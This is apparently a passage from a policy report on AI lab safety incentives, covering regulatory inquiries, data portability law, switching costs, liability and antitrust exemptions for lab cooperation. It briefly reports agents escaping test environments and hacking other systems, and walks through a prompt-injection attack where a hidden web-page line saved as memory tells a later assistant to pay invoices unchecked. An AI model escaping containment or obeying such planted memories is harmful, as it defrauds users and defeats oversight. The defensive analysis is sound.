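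### Pressure from governments

Official inquiries are easier to distinguish from competition, because a lab can face one whether or not its customers can leave. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC had reportedly demanded documents about accidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models.

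The European Commission has asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after they disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts these tests outside the EU's AI Act.

Under that law, the Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is more. For a lab with $40 billion in annual sales, the maximum is $1.2 billion, the revenue it would lose if customers who provide 3% of its sales left for a year. Customers had little reason to leave over the hacking, since the victims were other companies, but the Commission could still fine the labs for it.

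Laws also affect which dangers a lab has to consider. When OpenAI revised its voluntary Preparedness Framework in 2025, it stopped using it to assess whether models could manipulate people, and said it would deal with that risk through its terms of service. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new rules in California and the EU. This one includes harmful manipulation among its main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

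The American inquiry could lead labs to promise less about safety if it ends in penalties only for broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that breaks a public safety promise is easier to accuse of deception than one that never made the promise.

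## Would making it easier to switch improve safety?

Rules that make it easier to leave an AI assistant would probably push labs to treat their own users better. They would do much less for people who aren't users, and might weaken the safeguards that protect those people. So far the law requires only basic support for switching assistants, so most of the evidence comes from phones, banks and economic models.

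### What the law requires

Portability is a user's ability to take data such as chats and memories to another provider. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has made this a right since 2018. A ChatGPT user in France can ask OpenAI for the personal data she has provided, in a format that software can read, and OpenAI normally has a month to reply. She can also ask OpenAI to send the data directly to another company if this is technically feasible.

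A user's messages and uploaded files count as data she has provided, and so does behavior the company has observed, such as her search history. Data the company has inferred about her does not count, as Zhang explains. This reading comes from the *Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679*, which the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, adopted from its predecessor.

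An assistant's memory can contain both facts the user provided and inferences drawn from her chats. If a user tells ChatGPT to remember that she is vegetarian, she has provided that fact. If ChatGPT infers from her questions about recipes that she is trying to lose weight, OpenAI could argue that its own software created that note. She could still see the note under her separate right of access, which covers inferences, but OpenAI would not have to supply it in a form that Claude can load. This gap matters less for assistants than for most products, because she can take the chats behind the inference to a new assistant, which can draw the same inference from them.

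The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further for the services it covers. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission and EDPB (2025), a company with a designated service must provide free portability, including continuous real-time access. If this applied to assistants, a user could have her chats copied to a second assistant while still using the first, which would help people who want two assistants as well as those who want to leave. The draft excludes inferred data here too, although Zhang had read the law's wording as including it. Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reported in May that the final version was due by the end of the year.

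But this duty does not yet apply to any AI assistant. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists 23 designated services from seven companies, and none is an AI assistant. ICLE, an American research center, notes that the Commission can't designate a lab for its AI product alone unless the product fits one of the law's existing categories. The most likely category is "virtual assistant", which lawmakers wrote with Siri and Alexa in mind. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* quotes the definition, which requires that the software "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". A chatbot that only answers questions may not meet this definition, but one that books restaurants and sends email seems to. The Commission decided in April not to revise the law, and said it would assess whether some AI services belong in this category.

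ChatGPT's search function might also bring OpenAI under the DMA. On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think this makes designation under the DMA conceivable, because the DMA also covers search engines. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the DMA's threshold of 45 million, but the DMA also sets thresholds for a company's size and its number of business users. Newly designated companies get six months to comply, so OpenAI would have no portability duty under the DMA before mid-2027.

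The European Commission has moved faster on interoperability, the ability of products from different firms to work together. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announces that Google must give rival assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has from July 2027. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in another app. From January 2027, Google must also share anonymized search data with rivals, including chatbots that search the web. Google keeps some control, because five of the Android features will require certification under a scheme it runs, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026).

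The United Kingdom kept Article 20 after it left the EU. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also set rules for companies with "strategic market status". In October 2025, the CMA gave that status to Google's search business, including the AI answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant.

The United States has no general national right to portability. California lets residents request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences, which goes further than the EU's portability right. Utah passed a portability law in 2025, but wrote it for social networks. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025), Tennessee attorney general Jonathan Skrmetti and legal scholar Kevin Frazier urged states to require portability and interoperability from AI labs, without specifying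 the technical method.

### Lessons from browsers, phones and banks

Zhang argues that data portability reduces lock-in less than lawmakers expect, because users rarely want to take the data that rivals need. Someone who leaves Chrome will want her saved passwords, since resetting them takes hours, but they won't help a rival improve its browser. Google's profile of her interests might help a rival, but she can't see it and has no reason to move it.

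Portability also can't move features that aren't data, such as a browser's layout or an assistant's manner of talking. Zhang adds that many people aren't locked in by data, citing a study of 14.2 million search engine users in which half had switched engines mid-session at least once. Zhang concludes that a narrow portability right like the GDPR's is enough to deal with obstacles sellers create on purpose, and that extending it to inferred data would be pointless.

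This argument only partly fits assistants. Unlike passwords moved to a new browser, chats moved to a rival assistant can improve its answers to the user. One user's chats are still of little use for training the rival's model, which would take chats from millions of people.

Portability could even strengthen a large lab's position, though this is conjecture for assistants. A rule that covers every company costs small companies more per user. If an export tool costs $2 million to build, a company with 1 billion users spends a fifth of a cent per user, while a company with 1 million users spends $2. The DMA avoids this problem by covering only the largest companies, but the GDPR does not. Large companies may also attract more of the people who switch. A study that Zhang cites found that incumbents offered the most generous tools for both importing and exporting data, and Google's import tool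 for Gemini fits this pattern.

Phone numbers are the best-known success of portability. The toll-free numbers that Viard studied became cheaper once American businesses could keep them when changing carriers. Mobile customers began to gain the same right in November 2003. The economist Minjung Park found that prices then fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes and by nearly 7% on the largest plans.

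Bank accounts are a less encouraging case. Since September 2013, a free service in the United Kingdom has moved customers' accounts to a new bank within seven working days and redirected their salaries and bills. Yet the Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2016 that only about 3% of personal customers changed banks each year, although the average customer could have saved £92 a year by switching.

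The two results are not strictly comparable, because the phone studies measured prices and the CMA measured how many people switched. Prices can fall even when few customers leave, if companies worry that more might. The products also differ. Phone networks are much alike, and a customer's phone number was a large part of what she stood to lose by switching. A bank customer had to work out which account suited her, and could easily put off a saving of £92. Assistants are like phone networks in that many users already know a rival, but they are like bank accounts in that few users could say how much they would gain by switching, particularly in safety.

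The Commission's review of the DMA gives early results from other services. More than 40 companies, most of them small, have built the new portability tools into their products, and smaller browsers have reported a surge in use since phones began showing users a choice of browser. These results don't show whether portability led people to leave a large platform. The Commission also found that users often don't know about their new options.

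### What would change if switching were easy

If a rule made assistants easy to leave, a lab would gain less by releasing first. In the main example from the model by Choi and colleagues, both labs release without testing when the one that releases early would keep 70% of the market, an advantage of 20 percentage points over an even split. Both labs might wait if easier switching cut that advantage to below 14 points, and they would certainly wait if it fell below 7. If chats and memories accounted for a quarter of the advantage, making them fully portable would leave 15 points, and both labs would still release without testing.

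The model supports the claim that easier switching reduces the pressure to rush, but nobody knows how much of a real lab's head start comes from data that users could take with them. In some of the model's cases, a smaller head start does harm because neither lab wants to release first, and both may later release products with a flaw that their tests missed.

The better-supported benefit is that users could leave more easily after a failure. Theory and the English heart attack study both suggest that the threat of people leaving improves quality, but it works only when users find out about the failure. Leaving also doesn't undo the harm. Exporting chats only copies them, so if a user leaves after a data leak, her chats stay on the old provider's computers until she has them deleted.

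Labs would also earn less from each subscriber. The card study implied that the most profitable margin on a $20 subscription is about $4.35. If easier switching made customers slightly more sensitive to price, so that a 10% price rise cut demand by 50% instead of 46%, the margin would fall to $4, and a lab with 50 million subscribers would lose $210 million a year. We can only guess whether the lab would have spent that money on safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model of the race to AGI, extra resources can make the outcome either safer or more dangerous.

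Some economists expect portability to weaken privacy. Zhang cites a paper by Jan Krämer and Nadine Stüdlein in which the right to move data gives an established provider less reason to protect its users' privacy. The established provider's customers still end up better off, but the new provider's customers end up worse off. Michael Wohlfarth, whom Zhang also cites, finds that new providers have an incentive to make users reveal more. Neither paper is about AI assistants, but both suggest that regulators should watch how much data a new assistant collects from the people it attracts.

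### What can go wrong with an import

An assistant's memory may store details of a diagnosis, an affair and a friend's confession in a single file. Anyone who breaks into the account could export in minutes what would take days to read on screen.

Continuous access carries more risk than a single download. Under the draft DMA guidelines, a user can authorize it for as long as she keeps the account, and the provider should not remind her more than once every three months. If the guidelines applied to assistants, someone who tricked her into giving that permission could read her new chats for months before she noticed. The guidelines also let her transfer data she supplied about other people, so a friend's confession could go to a company the friend has never used. The provider should offer her a way to leave such data out, and warn her that she is responsible for it if she includes it.

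Imported memories can also contain hidden instructions. Suppose an attacker hides a line on a web page telling assistants to remember that the user wants invoices paid without checking. A user's assistant summarizes the page and saves the line as a memory. When she switches to a rival, she exports her memories without reading them all, and the new assistant, which may have access to her email and card, treats the line as her own preference. The new lab had no chance to block the attack when the page was read, because its assistant didn't read it. The lab could reduce the danger by showing her each imported entry and by treating entries as information about her rather than as commands. Any estimate of how often attackers would try this is a guess, but the attack would require only features that assistants already have.

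Google, like Apple, objects on security grounds to opening phones to rival assistants. It argues that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass protections built into the hardware (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Certification could protect users from careless assistants, but it would be more convincing if someone other than Google ran it, since Google's Gemini competes with those assistants.

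### Customer choice can't protect strangers

Easier switching could weaken the safeguards that protect people other than the customer. The earlier user's $40 switching cost, spread over 12 months, gives her lab $3.33 a month of slack. Suppose a filter against cyberattacks also blocks some of her harmless requests, and she would pay $2 a month to avoid this. The lab can add the filter and still keep her. But if portability cuts her switching cost to $12, or $1 a month, she leaves for a rival without the filter.

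The New York emissions tests followed the same pattern with luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched. Lock-in lets a lab protect people who aren't its customers without losing many users, but doesn't give it a reason to do so. A lab that doesn't care about cyberattacks can instead charge more or cut its privacy staff.

If the law required every lab to use the filter, the user could not avoid it by switching to a competing assistant, though she might still download an open-weight model without one. Portability is therefore safer when combined with minimum standards for harms that customers don't bear.

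### Rules aimed at safety itself

The main alternatives act on a lab's decisions directly, and most don't depend on users leaving.

| Measure | Whom it mainly protects | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portability and interoperability | Users | Users notice failures and want to leave | May reward labs with weaker safeguards for strangers |
| Liability | Users and strangers | Victims can trace the harm to a lab | A lab can't pay more than it owns |
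| Mandatory testing | Users and strangers | Tests find the danger before release | Tests miss new dangers |
| Mandatory disclosure | Users, and strangers if regulators act | Somebody can check and use the information | Knowing about a danger doesn't remove it |
| Legal protection for cooperation | Mostly strangers | Labs want to cooperate | Can shelter collusion |

Liability and easier switching can support each other. In the example from Choi and colleagues' model, liability must be about 5.4 times one period's profit from the whole market to ensure that both labs wait. If portability halved the head start, 4.7 times would be enough. Courts could then set lower penalties, which would be easier for a lab to pay.

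A testing requirement works no matter how large the head start is. In the same example, a law that forced both labs to test first would benefit them as well as the public. How well a real requirement worked would depend on the quality of the tests and on whether a regulator could tell a thorough test from a quick one. The EU's AI Act already requires labs to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

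Disclosure rules can reveal harms that users don't notice. From January 2027 the Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess the risks that ChatGPT's search poses to elections, public health, children and mental well-being, and to undergo independent audits. Approved outside researchers will be able to request data to study those risks, and could look for patterns that no single user would see, such as health answers that rely on poor sources. But ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. Much of the flattery that users enjoy occurs in ordinary chat, so auditors and researchers might not examine it.

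### Should competition law let labs cooperate?

Labs could reduce some dangers by working together, but agreements between competitors can break American antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several forms of collaboration, including testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, sharing computing power for safety tests, and pausing development together when a model crosses a danger threshold.

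Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Joint testing would probably get this milder treatment. A joint pause is riskier for the labs because holding back products restricts output, which antitrust law aims to prevent.

Allowing the labs to talk might be enough if each would wait when it trusted the other to do the same. If a head start is so valuable that a lab would go ahead even then, the labs would need a binding contract, the kind of agreement their lawyers would be most wary of signing.

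Felstead proposes several ways to make cooperation legally safer for the labs. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyberattacks. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, later became the commission's chair. Labs can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but Felstead considers this more burdensome.

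Critics could reasonably object that labs would use such protection to collude. Two labs that agreed to delay their new models for three months in the name of safety could keep selling the old ones without fear of being overtaken. They would also learn each other's release dates and spending plans in their meetings, which could help them coordinate prices. Outsiders would find this collusion hard to detect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already runs an arrangement for sharing safety information, but Felstead notes that few of the arrangement's details are public.

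Felstead responds by keeping the exemption narrow. It would protect a pause only if the labs could show that the pause reduced a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability, and the process would be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Agreements on prices or customers would remain illegal. This answers much of the objection if someone other than the labs confirms the danger. If the labs run the test and interpret the result themselves, a time limit can reduce the harm from a false alarm but not prevent one.

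Even with review, labs that agree on a common standard may stop trying to exceed it. This matters most for privacy and reliability, where customers sometimes reward the lab that does best. It matters less for preventing biological weapons or cyberattacks, where customers seldom reward any lab. An exemption limited to dangers like these would leave labs free to compete for users on privacy and reliability.
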